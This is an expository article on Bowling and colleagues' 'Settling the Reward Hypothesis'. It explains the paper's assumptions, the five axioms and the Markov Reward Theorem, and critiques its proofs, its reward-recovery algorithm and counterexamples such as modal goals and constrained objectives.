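# "Settling the Reward Hypothesis": when goals can be expressed as scalar rewards

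## The reward hypothesis and how the paper makes it precise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions produce the most reward, a numerical signal. The program is called the agent, and everything outside it is called the environment (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The agent receives an observation and picks an action, the environment responds with a new observation, and the cycle repeats. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action, given what has happened so far.

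A robot vacuum cleaner's observations, for example, are camera images and bumper readings, and its actions are movements. Its programmer might give it a reward of 1 for every patch of dirt it picks up and −1 for every collision. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which is the average over all the ways a run could go, each weighted by its probability. If the robot runs forever, that sum may grow without limit, so programmers often add a discount, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later.

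Everything the programmer wants from the robot has to fit into those numbers. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proposed that it always can. His reward hypothesis is about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". He claims that every goal can be "well thought of" as the "maximization" of one quantity, the expected value of "the cumulative sum" of rewards, where the reward is a "received scalar signal". Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. "Scalar" means a single number, as opposed to one score for safety and another for speed. Reward in this sense is different from pleasure. Taha gives the example of an athlete who puts up with pain in training to achieve something later.

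The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition he repeats in McCarthy (2007), *What is Artificial Intelligence?*. If he is right, and if every goal amounts to a sum of rewards, as the reward hypothesis claims, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They add in a footnote that the converse may hold too, since a system able to achieve every goal would be maximising reward at least implicitly. Sutton's word "all" matters here because if some ordinary goals have no equivalent in reward, a perfect reward maximiser could still lack part of what McCarthy meant by intelligence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the hypothesis among three assumptions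 that have shaped the field.

Michael Bowling and John Martin, of the University of Alberta and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), wrote the 2023 paper with David Abel and Will Dabney of Google DeepMind. Martin was also at Intel Labs. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They aimed to find the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply confirm or reject it, and they arrived at five axioms. Sutton's wording is too loose to prove anything about, so the paper first makes each phrase precise with an assumption.

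### Goals as rankings of histories

Assumption 1 deals with "goals and purposes". Its smallest unit is the transition, one observation followed by one action. A history is a finite, possibly empty, sequence of transitions, $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_n, a_n$. A goal is a preference relation that ranks probability distributions over histories. It has to rank distributions because environments and policies can both involve chance. For two distributions A and B, $A \succsim B$ means A is at least as good as B, and $A \sim B$ means they are equally good. "Settling the Reward Hypothesis" assumes finite sets of observations and actions, though its authors suspect that countable sets would also work.

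No environment appears in this definition. The owner of the vacuum cleaner might rank every history that ends with a clean kitchen above every history that ends with a dirty one, and the ranking stands whether the flat has one room or nine. It even covers histories that no real flat could produce. The environment comes in afterwards, as a limit on what can happen. Given an environment $e$ and a policy $\pi$, the probability of a particular history of $n$ transitions is a product with one factor for each observation and one for each action:

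$$D_n^{\pi}(o_1,a_1,\ldots,o_n,a_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i\mid o_1,a_1,\ldots,a_{i-1})\;\pi(a_i\mid o_1,a_1,\ldots,o_i)$$

In the paper, both the next observation and the next action may depend on everything that came before. This drops the assumption, made in much of reinforcement learning theory, that the current state of the environment contains all that matters for the future.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from histories rather than policies, although the eventual aim is a good policy. In 2021, Abel, Dabney and five colleagues defined some tasks as rankings of policies, and found rankings that no reward based only on the latest experience could reproduce. Bowling and colleagues think this approach specifies too much, because whoever ranks the policies has already decided how to behave and the agent need only carry out the top one. McCarthy defined intelligence as the computing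 that gets from a goal to the behaviour that achieves it, so a goal that already contains the behaviour requires very little intelligence. Abel and the psychologist Mark Ho (2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*) later gave a second reason for starting from histories. The agent in this setting only receives a stream of observations, so they argue that whatever it wants has to show up in its observable experience.

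Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, raises an objection to histories, too. If an agent takes a risk and nothing goes wrong, judging that one trajectory requires guessing how the agent would have behaved had things gone badly. Pitis therefore ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. The objection has less force against distributions over histories, because a distribution includes the histories in which things go badly, along with their probabilities and the agent's actions in them.

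### From histories to policies, and from rewards to totals

Assumption 2 turns the ranking of histories into a ranking of policies. In a given environment, $\pi_1$ is at least as good as $\pi_2$ if there is some step $N$ such that the distribution $D_n^{\pi_1}$ is at least as good as $D_n^{\pi_2}$ for every $n \geq N$. The order of the two distributions may change before step $N$. This rule covers both goals with a deadline and goals that never end.

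Assumption 3 does the same job for "the cumulative sum". It supposes a reward function $r$ and a discount function $\gamma$, each of which assigns a number to every transition, with the discounts between 0 and 1. The expected total after $n$ steps is

$$V_n^{\pi}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}\big[\Gamma_i\, r(O_i,A_i)\big],\qquad \Gamma_1=1,\quad \Gamma_{i+1}=\Gamma_i\,\gamma(O_i,A_i)$$

The reward at step $i$ is multiplied by $\Gamma_i$, the product of the discounts of all earlier transitions, and then averaged over chance. A policy's total at any step is the sum of these averages up to that step. The first reward counts in full because no transitions come before it. Judged by reward, one policy is at least as good as another if its total is at least as high at every step from some $N$ onward. This is the rule of Assumption 2, applied to totals instead of distributions.

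Unusually, the discount can change from one transition to the next. The paper takes this idea from White (2016), *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, and it allows one formula to replace several. If every discount is the same number below 1, the formula gives the standard discounted sum.

Episodic tasks, which end and start over like games of chess, need a discount of 0 at the end of the episode. White illustrates this with a chain of three states. The agent starts in the first state, can step left or right, and receives a reward of −1 for every step. A step right from the third state finishes the task and returns the agent to the start. That transition has a discount of 0, and all the others have a discount of 1. An agent that walks straight through therefore gets a total of −3, and rewards from later episodes don't change it. Older treatments had to add an imaginary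 final state where the agent stays forever and receives no reward. Attaching the 0 to the first state itself wouldn't work, because a step left from the second state would then also appear to finish the task, with a total reward of only −1 from that state.

With every discount at 1, the formula handles tasks that people judge by average reward per step. The totals may then grow forever, but only their order matters. Suppose $\pi_1$ spends 100 on a better machine and then earns 2 a step, while $\pi_2$ earns 1 a step from the outset. After $n$ steps the totals are $2n - 100$ and $n$, so $\pi_1$ leads from step 101 on. Bowling and colleagues prove in general that if two policies have long-run averages and one average is higher, that policy's total eventually becomes higher and stays higher. This is because each policy's average to date eventually stays within half the gap between the two long-run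 averages of its own long-run value, and from then on the two cannot cross. They prove a similar result about bias for policies with equal averages. Bias is the long-run amount by which a policy's total exceeds its average reward times the number of steps. A policy with total $n + 5$ therefore beats one with total $n$, although both average 1 a step in the long run.

Pitis gives an example where a single fixed discount fails. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, worth 100, 0 and 50, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. These values seem rational, but a model with three states and a fixed discount, with rewards chosen to fit the best policy, puts two of the paths in the wrong order, whatever the discount. Pitis goes further than Bowling and colleagues by allowing some discounts above 1, provided that the future is still discounted in the long run.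 Neither framework is designed for hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on the future falls steeply at first and then levels off.

### Policies that cannot be compared

The eventual rule can leave two policies incomparable. For example, an agent might have three actions, "up" with a reward of 1, "down" with a reward of −1 and "rest" with a reward of 0, with every discount equal to 1. Policy $\pi_1$ alternates up and down from the start, so its running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Policy $\pi_2$ rests once and then does the same, so its total goes 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. $\pi_1$ is ahead at every odd step and $\pi_2$ at every even step. There is no $N$ after which either policy always stays level or ahead, so neither is at least as good as the other. They aren't tied either, because a tie would require each to be at least as good as the other.

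The two results on average reward do not help. Both policies average 0, and neither has a bias value because the totals never converge. Discounting makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out, because two discounted totals can converge to the same limit while overtaking each other at every step.

So the ranking of policies can have gaps even when the goal compares every pair of distributions over histories. These gaps don't undermine the hypothesis itself, because if the goal ranks histories by their totals, Assumptions 2 and 3 leave exactly the same pairs of policies unranked. They are a bigger problem for the word "maximization", because if these two policies were the only ones open to the agent, the rule would not determine which to follow.

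Bowling and colleagues call their rule one simple way to handle infinite sequences and point to two others. Sobel's *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (1975) studies endless decision problems with a preference order instead of numerical rewards, and relies on a condition called countable transitivity. Pitis adopts a comparable condition, horizon continuity. (Bowling and colleagues print the two names in the opposite order.) Horizon continuity requires that if an agent follows one policy for $n$ steps and then switches to another, the value of this hybrid approaches the value of following the first policy forever as $n$ grows.

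Pitis's framework assigns a utility to every plan, so any two plans can be compared. But the up-and-down agent violates horizon continuity, because the value of alternating for $n$ steps and then resting goes 1, 0, 1, 0 as $n$ grows and does not converge. An agent that earns an undiscounted reward of 1 at every step forever also violates it. Pitis makes all plans comparable by excluding the endless undiscounted goals that Bowling and colleagues wanted to include. For a paper about *all* goals, Bowling and colleagues' choice seems better.

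### When the two rankings agree

Assumption 4 defines the remaining phrase, "well thought of", to mean that for any preference relation, there is a reward function and a discount function such that ranking policies by reward gives the same order as ranking them by goal. The entire order must match, not just the best policy.

The earlier formal version of the hypothesis, which Abel still teaches, says that for any task and any environment, there is a suitable reward function (Abel and Herrmann, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning* slides). That wording permits a different reward function for each environment. Bowling and colleagues keep the environment fixed in their notation, but they define goals without reference to it. When a goal meets their axioms, a single pair of reward and discount functions works in every environment, so the vacuum cleaner's rewards would not have to change if its owner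 moved house.

### The agent's goals and the designer's

The word "received" in Sutton's sentence is still open to interpretation. The agent might find the reward in its own observations or compute it from them. Bowling and colleagues call goals of this kind subjective, and Assumptions 1 to 4 describe them. Alternatively, someone else might watch and send the agent a reward. These goals are objective, meaning that they belong to a designer with a separate view of events. Most practical work is of this second kind, such as when people show a robot what to do or tell it which of two attempts was better.

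The designer may see more than the agent. A vacuum cleaner with a forward-facing camera never sees the vase it knocked over behind it, but its owner does. Assumption 5 therefore restates Assumption 1 using the designer's observations, which may include the agent's actions, instead of the agent's observations.

Assumption 6 restates the cumulative sum. The designer could send the agent rewards and discounts separately, or do the discounting first and send a single number. "Settling the Reward Hypothesis" uses the single number because the standard set-up has only one channel for reward. The agent then simply adds up what it receives, but the same event can produce different rewards at different times. With a constant discount of 0.9, a clean kitchen worth 10 to the owner gives the robot a reward of 10 at the first step and 8.1 at the third, and the owner has to keep track of the discounting.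 Assumption 6 also has a strict ">" where Assumption 3 has "≥", which looks like a slip, since read literally it would mean that no policy is at least as good as itself.

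## The five axioms and the theorem

Under Assumption 1, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over histories, so the task is to find which rankings a reward function and a discount function can reproduce. Four of the five axioms come from the decision theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (vNM) published in 1944. Their theory gives conditions for ranking gambles by expected utility, the average value of a gamble's outcomes, weighted by probability.

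### Four axioms for ranking gambles

Let A, B and C be any distributions over histories, and let $pA+(1-p)C$ be a gamble that draws a history from A with probability $p$ and from C otherwise. The vNM axioms, with the vacuum cleaner's owner as the example, are:

- Completeness: $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both. The owner may call a clean kitchen and a clean hall equally good, but may not leave them unranked.
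- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. An owner who ranks the kitchen above the hall and the hall above the bedroom must rank the kitchen above the bedroom.
- Independence: for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA+(1-p)C \succsim pB+(1-p)C$. If the owner prefers a clean kitchen to a clean hall, then a coin flip between a clean kitchen and a flat battery must beat a coin flip between a clean hall and a flat battery.
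- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some $p$ from 0 to 1 makes $pA+(1-p)C \sim B$. If a clean flat is better than a clean kitchen, and a broken vase is worse than both, there must be a break-even gamble. The owner might find a 95% chance of a clean flat and a 5% chance of a broken vase exactly as good as a clean kitchen for certain.

A utility function $u$ assigns a number to every history. According to the vNM utility theorem, a ranking satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a $u$ such that $A \succsim B$ exactly when the average of $u$ is at least as high under A as under B. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) illustrates how to build one. The best outcome gets 1, the worst gets 0, and every other outcome gets its break-even probability. The clean kitchen above therefore has a utility of 0.95. A plain ranking of the three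 outcomes would not show that the kitchen is much closer to the clean flat than to the broken vase.

The only changes to the utilities that preserve every comparison of gambles are multiplying them all by the same positive number, adding the same constant to them all, or both. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, verified the theorem for finitely many outcomes in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs step by step. "Settling the Reward Hypothesis" has infinitely many histories, but each distribution involves only finitely many.

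### A reward that may need the whole history

The vNM axioms already give a reward. Write $h\cdot t$ for a history $h$ followed by a transition $t$. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for $t$ as the utility it adds:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

When the agent adds up these rewards without discounting, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty history. The policy with the highest expected sum of rewards therefore also has the highest expected utility. This means the reward hypothesis holds trivially for any goal that satisfies the vNM axioms, as long as the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

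That can take a lot of memory. Suppose the owner wants the robot to return to its dock, but only after cleaning. Docking earns 1 if the robot has already cleaned and 0 otherwise, but the latest observation and action may not show whether it has. A robot with ten observations and four actions has 40 possible transitions and about $10^{16}$ histories of length ten, each of which could need its own utility. A Markov reward with a transition-dependent discount needs only 80 numbers, a reward and a discount for each transition.

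### Temporal γ-indifference

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about how strongly a goal favours one prospect over another. A ranking of gambles can express this without mentioning utilities. If A beats B by as much as C beats D, then $u(A)-u(B)=u(C)-u(D)$. Moving the negative terms across and halving gives

$$\tfrac12 u(A)+\tfrac12 u(D)=\tfrac12 u(B)+\tfrac12 u(C)$$

Since the utility of a gamble is an average, this is the same as being indifferent between two coin flips, $\tfrac12A+\tfrac12D \sim \tfrac12B+\tfrac12C$.

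The new axiom uses the same method with unequal weights. Let $t\cdot A$ be the distribution in which transition $t$ happens first and a history drawn from A follows. The preference for $t\cdot A$ over $t\cdot B$ should be $\gamma(t)$ times as strong as the preference for A over B:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

Moving the negative terms across again, and dividing by $1+\gamma(t)$ so that the weights add up to 1, turns this into an indifference between two gambles:

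$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

This condition, temporal γ-indifference, must hold for every transition $t$ and all distributions A and B, with each $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. $\gamma(t)$ depends only on $t$, so it can't change with what happened earlier or with how good A and B are. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for a looser case, where how an agent combines present and future may vary with its history.

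When $\gamma(t)=1$, the axiom requires the owner to be indifferent to which of two equally likely histories $t$ delays. Suppose $t$ is a minute at the charger, $h_1$ ends with a clean flat, and $h_2$ ends with a broken vase. The owner may care a great deal about which history happens, but must not mind which one starts a minute late. With $\gamma(t)$ below 1, the owner would rather delay the history with the broken vase. With $\gamma(t)=0$, the axiom reduces to $t\cdot A\sim t\cdot B$, so nothing after $t$ makes any difference, as when an episode ends.

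### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function $r$ and a discount function $\gamma$, with discounts between 0 and 1, such that the preference relation ranks distributions by the average of a utility function with

$$u(\varepsilon)=0,\qquad u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the empty history. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives $r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$, which is the discounted total from Assumption 3. A policy's expected utility after $n$ steps therefore equals its expected total $V_n^\pi$, so policies rank the same under the goal and the reward. The theorem holds for any countable set of transitions, so it also covers goals stated over a designer's observations.

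The proof starts by assuming the axioms. The vNM theorem supplies a utility function, and subtracting a constant makes $u(\varepsilon)=0$. Let $r(t)=u(t)$, the utility of the history that contains only $t$. Setting $A=h$ and $B=\varepsilon$ in the fifth axiom, replacing both gambles by their expected utilities and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives

$$u(t\cdot h)+\gamma(t)u(\varepsilon)=u(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$$

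Since $u(\varepsilon)=0$, this is the formula in the theorem. For the other direction, assume the formula. A ranking by expected utility satisfies the vNM axioms automatically. Averaging the formula over A and over B gives

$$u(t\cdot A)-\gamma(t)u(A)=r(t)=u(t\cdot B)-\gamma(t)u(B)$$

Adding $\gamma(t)u(A)+\gamma(t)u(B)$ to both ends and dividing by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives the fifth axiom.

As an example, let transition $x$ have a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.5, and let $y$ have a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9. Then

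$$u(x\cdot y)=2+0.5\times1=2.5,\qquad u(y\cdot x)=1+0.9\times2=2.8$$

On its own, $x$ is worth twice as much as $y$, but having $y$ first is better because $x$ halves the value of whatever follows it. We can check the fifth axiom with $t=x$, $A=y$ and $B=\varepsilon$. The weights are $1/1.5=2/3$ and $0.5/1.5=1/3$. The left-hand gamble is worth $\tfrac23\times2.5+\tfrac13\times0=\tfrac53$, and the right-hand gamble is worth $\tfrac23\times2+\tfrac13\times1=\tfrac53$.

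The goal fixes the rewards up to multiplication by a positive number. Adding 1 to every reward generally produces a different goal. If every discount is 1, for instance, this change gives each history an extra point per transition, which makes long histories more attractive. Unless the goal treats all histories as equally good, it also fixes the discounts, so a programmer who changes the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 for convenience changes the goal.

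### Recovering rewards from preferences

If a goal satisfies the axioms, its owner can find the rewards and discounts by answering questions of the form "which of these do you prefer?" The algorithm that Bowling and colleagues propose asks only about the empty history, each transition $t$ on its own, and each transition repeated, $t\cdot t$. It sorts these outcomes from worst to best. For each one, it then searches for the gamble between the best and the worst that is equally good, narrowing down the probability with every answer. An outcome's utility is its break-even probability minus that of the empty history. The reward for $t$ is $u(t)$, and because $u(t\cdot t)=r(t)+\gamma(t)r(t)$, the discount is

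$$\gamma(t)=\frac{u(t\cdot t)}{r(t)}-1$$

In the example, the outcomes from worst to best are $\varepsilon$, $y$, $y\cdot y$, $x$ and $x\cdot x$, with utilities of 0, 1, 1.9, 2 and 3. The owner's answers would give break-even probabilities of 0, 1/3, 19/30, 2/3 and 1. From these, the algorithm recovers rewards of 2/3 for $x$ and 1/3 for $y$, which are the original rewards divided by three. The formula gives the original discounts, 0.5 for $x$ and 0.9 for $y$.

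For $m$ transitions, the stated running time is of order $2m\log m$, most of it for sorting. This assumes each search for a break-even probability takes constant time, although each halving of the error takes about one more question. The algorithm is efficient relative to the number of transitions, but that number can be very large. A camera with 100 black-and-white pixels can produce about $10^{30}$ images, each of which is a separate observation.

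The formula for the discount also fails when $r(t)=0$. The published algorithm computes $u(t\cdot t)/u(t)-1$ with no exception for this case, and its loop includes the empty history, whose utility is 0 by definition. Transitions with no reward are common. The vacuum cleaner gets 0 for every movement that neither picks up dirt nor causes a collision, so the formula gives $0/0-1$, which is undefined.

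This flaw affects only the algorithm and is easy to repair. The owner can answer questions about $t$ followed by some other transition $s$ that has a non-zero reward, which gives $\gamma(t)=[u(t\cdot s)-r(t)]/r(s)$. If no such $s$ exists, all histories have a utility of 0 and any discount will do. Choosing an $s$ with a large reward also helps when $r(t)$ is close to 0, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies any error in the search.

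### Discounts above 1

Pitis had derived a similar formula in 2019 from seven axioms about starting states and policies. Four are a version of the vNM axioms. The other three are horizon continuity, indifference between policies that produce identical behaviour from a given state, and dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency means that if an agent prefers one plan to another for the time after its next action, it still prefers that plan once it has acted.

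The proof relies mostly on dynamic consistency, which implies that utility before the action and expected utility after it rank the remaining plans in the same order. By the vNM theorem, the earlier utility must then equal the later one multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The constant is the reward and the multiplier is the discount. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) later dropped the axiom about identical behaviour, which the original definition of a prospect had made necessary.

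Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, starts from the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency alone, and applies Independence only to chance in the environment. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for random choices, which would violate Independence if the axiom also covered the agent's own randomness.

The 2019 argument does not require the multiplier to be below 1. A multiplier of 2 might suit a step in which the vacuum cleaner gains a second brush, which doubles the value of all later cleaning. Pitis explains that Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983 capped the multiplier at 1 by assuming that every sequence of events has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. Repeatedly adding a step with a multiplier above 1 to the front of a sequence would eventually push its utility past any bound. Pitis objects that an agent doesn't need preferences about impossible sequences,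 such as a game of chess in which every move is e4.

Bowling and colleagues can't make that objection, because their goals rank impossible histories as well. But they never assume that utilities are bounded, and with every discount at 1 their totals can already grow forever. They simply write the cap into the fifth axiom. Their proof would work for any discounts of 0 or more, so it doesn't need the cap, which excludes goals like the one with the second brush.

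### Memorylessness and Additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need only one axiom beyond vNM to obtain a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition, again with no upper limit on the multiplier. Their axiom, Memorylessness, requires that $A\succsim B$ exactly when $t\cdot A\succsim t\cdot B$. They derive the discount from the same vNM argument that Pitis used. Temporal γ-indifference instead includes the discount in its statement, which is why the proof of the Markov Reward Theorem takes only a few lines. Memorylessness seems easier to judge as a condition on goals, since the goal's owner only has to consider whether past events would ever reverse a choice about the future.

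Both axioms allow some surprising goals, such as one that prefers a bad start and a bad finish to a good start and a good finish. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.1 for starting a job well, or a reward of 1 and a discount of 1 for starting it badly. It then gets a reward of 10 for finishing well or 9 for finishing badly. A good start and a good finish total $2+0.1\times10=3$, while a bad start and a bad finish total $1+9=10$.

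A stronger axiom, Additivity, rules this out. It says that if two gambles share an opening, replacing it with another in both doesn't change which gamble is better, even when the rest of the two gambles differs. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that every multiplier can then be 1, which gives the plain sum of rewards. They add that the environment can still introduce a constant discount $\gamma$ if the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step.

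Bowling and colleagues state that, given the vNM axioms, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to Additivity when every discount is 1, and to Memorylessness when the discounts may be any nonnegative numbers. The equivalence with Memorylessness fails when a discount is 0. Suppose that A is strictly better than B and $\gamma(t)=0$. Then $t\cdot B$ is as good as $t\cdot A$, so Memorylessness would require B to be at least as good as A, which contradicts the assumption. The published proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes $\gamma(t)>0$.

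This gap matters because episodic tasks depend on discounts of 0. The 2022 paper did not need them because its environments can end a run themselves. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, close the gap by adding a clause to Memorylessness, which requires each event either to preserve all preferences about what follows or to make every possible future equally good. Events that make every future equally good are terminal, and they are exactly the events with a multiplier of 0.

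### Why the axioms are sufficient but not necessary

Bowling and colleagues conclude that, under Assumptions 1 to 4, the reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if the goal satisfies the five axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accordingly calls the hypothesis "axiomatically settled". But the "only if" is too strong. The theorem's "if and only if" holds for preferences over histories, while Assumption 4 only requires the reward to rank policies correctly. Assumption 2 compares two policies by their histories of the same length, but the axioms also restrict how a goal compares histories of different lengths.

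The following counterexample is a direct calculation, not a published result. Let $V(h)$ be the discounted total of a Markov reward with a constant discount of 0.5, and let a goal rank distributions by the average of

$$u(h)=V(h)+\text{length}(h)$$

After $n$ steps, a policy's expected utility is $V_n^\pi+n$. Every policy gets the same extra $n$, so this goal ranks policies exactly as $V$ does, in every environment.

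Yet the goal breaks the fifth axiom. Let $x$ have a reward of 1 and $y$ a reward of 0, so that $u(\varepsilon)=0$, $u(y)=1$ and $u(x)=2$. Putting $y$ in front of each of these histories changes their utilities to 1, 2 and 2.5. The difference between $x$ and $y$ shrinks from 1 to 0.5, which requires $\gamma(y)=0.5$. But the difference between $y$ and the empty history stays at 1, which requires $\gamma(y)=1$.

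The vNM axioms aren't necessary either. A goal that left histories of different lengths unranked would violate completeness without affecting any comparison of policies. The same is true of a goal that violates transitivity by ranking histories of fewer than ten transitions in a circle, because Assumption 2 lets the comparison start at a later step. A goal that breaks an axiom is therefore inexpressible as a Markov reward only if the violation affects how the goal ranks policies.

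## Goals that break an axiom or an assumption

Critics of the reward hypothesis have proposed many goals that no reward seems to capture. Each of these goals breaks an axiom or an assumption about what a goal is, and we can usually tell from which one it breaks whether a programmer can fix the problem.

### Tasks defined by policies

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who can only communicate a task to an agent, Bob, through rewards. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of fixed-length trajectories. Under each definition, some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. The paper also gives polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists.

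In the 2023 paper's "steady state" counterexample, the environment has a left and a right state, and the agent starts on the left. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action $a_2$ on the left and $a_1$ on the right. An agent that takes $a_2$ on the left never reaches the right state, so a policy that always takes $a_2$ produces exactly the same histories, yet Alice rejects it. Bowling and colleagues point out that this breaks Assumption 2, that policies are compared only by the histories they produce. Their verdict seems right. If Alice cares about the right state because someone might push the agent into it, the environment should include that possibility, and then the two policies would no longer have identical histories.

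The "entailment" counterexample is more serious. Alice wants the agent to take different actions in two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and doesn't mind which action it takes in which state. In $s_2$, she therefore prefers $a_2$ if the agent took $a_1$ in $s_1$, and $a_1$ if it took $a_2$. Her preference between the same two continuations reverses with the opening transition. This violates the fifth axiom, under which an opening transition can shrink or remove the difference between two prospects but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues mention only one of the two openings, which would be compatible with the axiom without the other.

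The conflict also shows up in the totals. Let $V_{ij}$ be the total for taking $a_i$ in $s_1$ and $a_j$ in $s_2$. If the agent alternates between the states and the discount is fixed, then

$$V_{12}+V_{21}=V_{11}+V_{22}$$

because both sides contain the same rewards. The two acceptable policies can't both beat the two unacceptable ones. Now suppose Alice accepts every policy except $a_2$ in both states. If she insists that the three acceptable policies have equal totals, the equation gives the fourth policy that total as well. If she only needs all three to beat the fourth, she can simply attach a lower reward to $a_2$.

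### Adding a memory

Augmenting the state fixes the entailment case. If the state includes a record of the agent's last action, Alice can give a reward of 1 in $s_2$ whenever the new action differs from the recorded one. The two openings now lead to different versions of $s_2$, so the opposite preferences no longer apply to the same continuations. For the robot that should dock only after cleaning, one bit recording whether it has cleaned is enough. Bowling and colleagues allow for this through objective goals, since the designer's observations may include a small machine that tracks whatever the reward depends on.

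Adding up objectives with different discounts creates a similar problem. In an example from *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. For a single step, play is better, 0.5 to 0.3. But after one step of play, playing again gives a total of $0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$, while working gives $0.5+0.9\times0.3=0.77$. The preference has reversed, which breaks the fifth axiom.

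The best plan is to play once and then work forever, for a total of 3.2. But an agent that forgets it has already played faces the same choice the next day, makes the same plan and plays again. It therefore plays forever, which is worth 1, when always working would have been worth 3. The proposed fix expands the state with one extra parameter per objective.

### Goals about what could have happened

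A record of the past doesn't help when a goal concerns events that never happen. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the start, which an agent can follow without ever going back. They call such tasks modal, from the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is told never to go anywhere it can't get back from. It drives down a step into a sunken living room and cleans there until its battery runs out. One flat has a ramp back up, and another has no way back. The robot's history can be the same in both flats, yet it followed the instruction only in the flat with the ramp. Assumption 1 ranks histories without reference to the environment, so it has to treat the two runs as equally good. Ranking distributions over histories doesn't help either,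 because a distribution covers only what might happen under the robot's own policy, under which it never tries to return.

Skalse and Abate represent a modal task as a reward that takes the environment's transition probabilities as an extra input. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies in the same way. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the extra input makes no real difference. The owner of a particular flat, for example, could list and penalize every place from which the robot can't return. Skalse and Abate object that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, when much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for unknown environments. A designer could instead add "return is possible" to the observations, which would bring the goal under Assumption 5, but the system would then need a way to determine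 whether return is possible.

This gap in the framework matters because people have good reasons to give such instructions. A robot trained in simulation to avoid only dangerous places may get too close to them if the simulation underestimates the risk. Telling it to also avoid places from which it could quickly reach danger gives it a margin for error.

### Limits on averages

Many goals involve several quantities at once. Bowling and colleagues use the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its owner can say how many minutes of delay a given amount of energy is worth, and likewise for safety, a weighted sum combines the three rewards into one scalar reward. Skalse and Abate show that, with a fixed discount, if any scalar reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several rewards, some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Except in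 degenerate cases, this means that no scalar reward can express the goal of ranking policies by their worst score across the rewards, or of maximising one score while keeping another above a threshold.

Researchers call problems with such a threshold constrained Markov decision processes. Let $r_1$ be a taxi's earnings and $r_2$ a safety score, and suppose the goal is to maximise expected $r_1$ while keeping expected $r_2$ at 0 or more. Any option that meets the limit beats any that doesn't. Consider three outcomes, written as $(r_1,r_2)$:

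$$X=(10,-1),\qquad Y=(1,0),\qquad Z=(0,1)$$

$Y$ beats $X$, because $X$ violates the limit. Mixing each evenly with $Z$ gives averages of $(5,0)$ for $X$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ for $Y$. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with $X$ earns more, so the order reverses and independence fails. Continuity fails too. Let $W=(2,0)$, which is better than $Y$. Any mixture of $W$ and $X$ that includes $X$ at all violates the limit and is worse than $Y$, while $W$ alone is better than $Y$, so there is no break-even point. (The 2023 paper makes both points with a different example, but treats the same history as violating the limit in one calculation and needs it to satisfy the limit in the other.)

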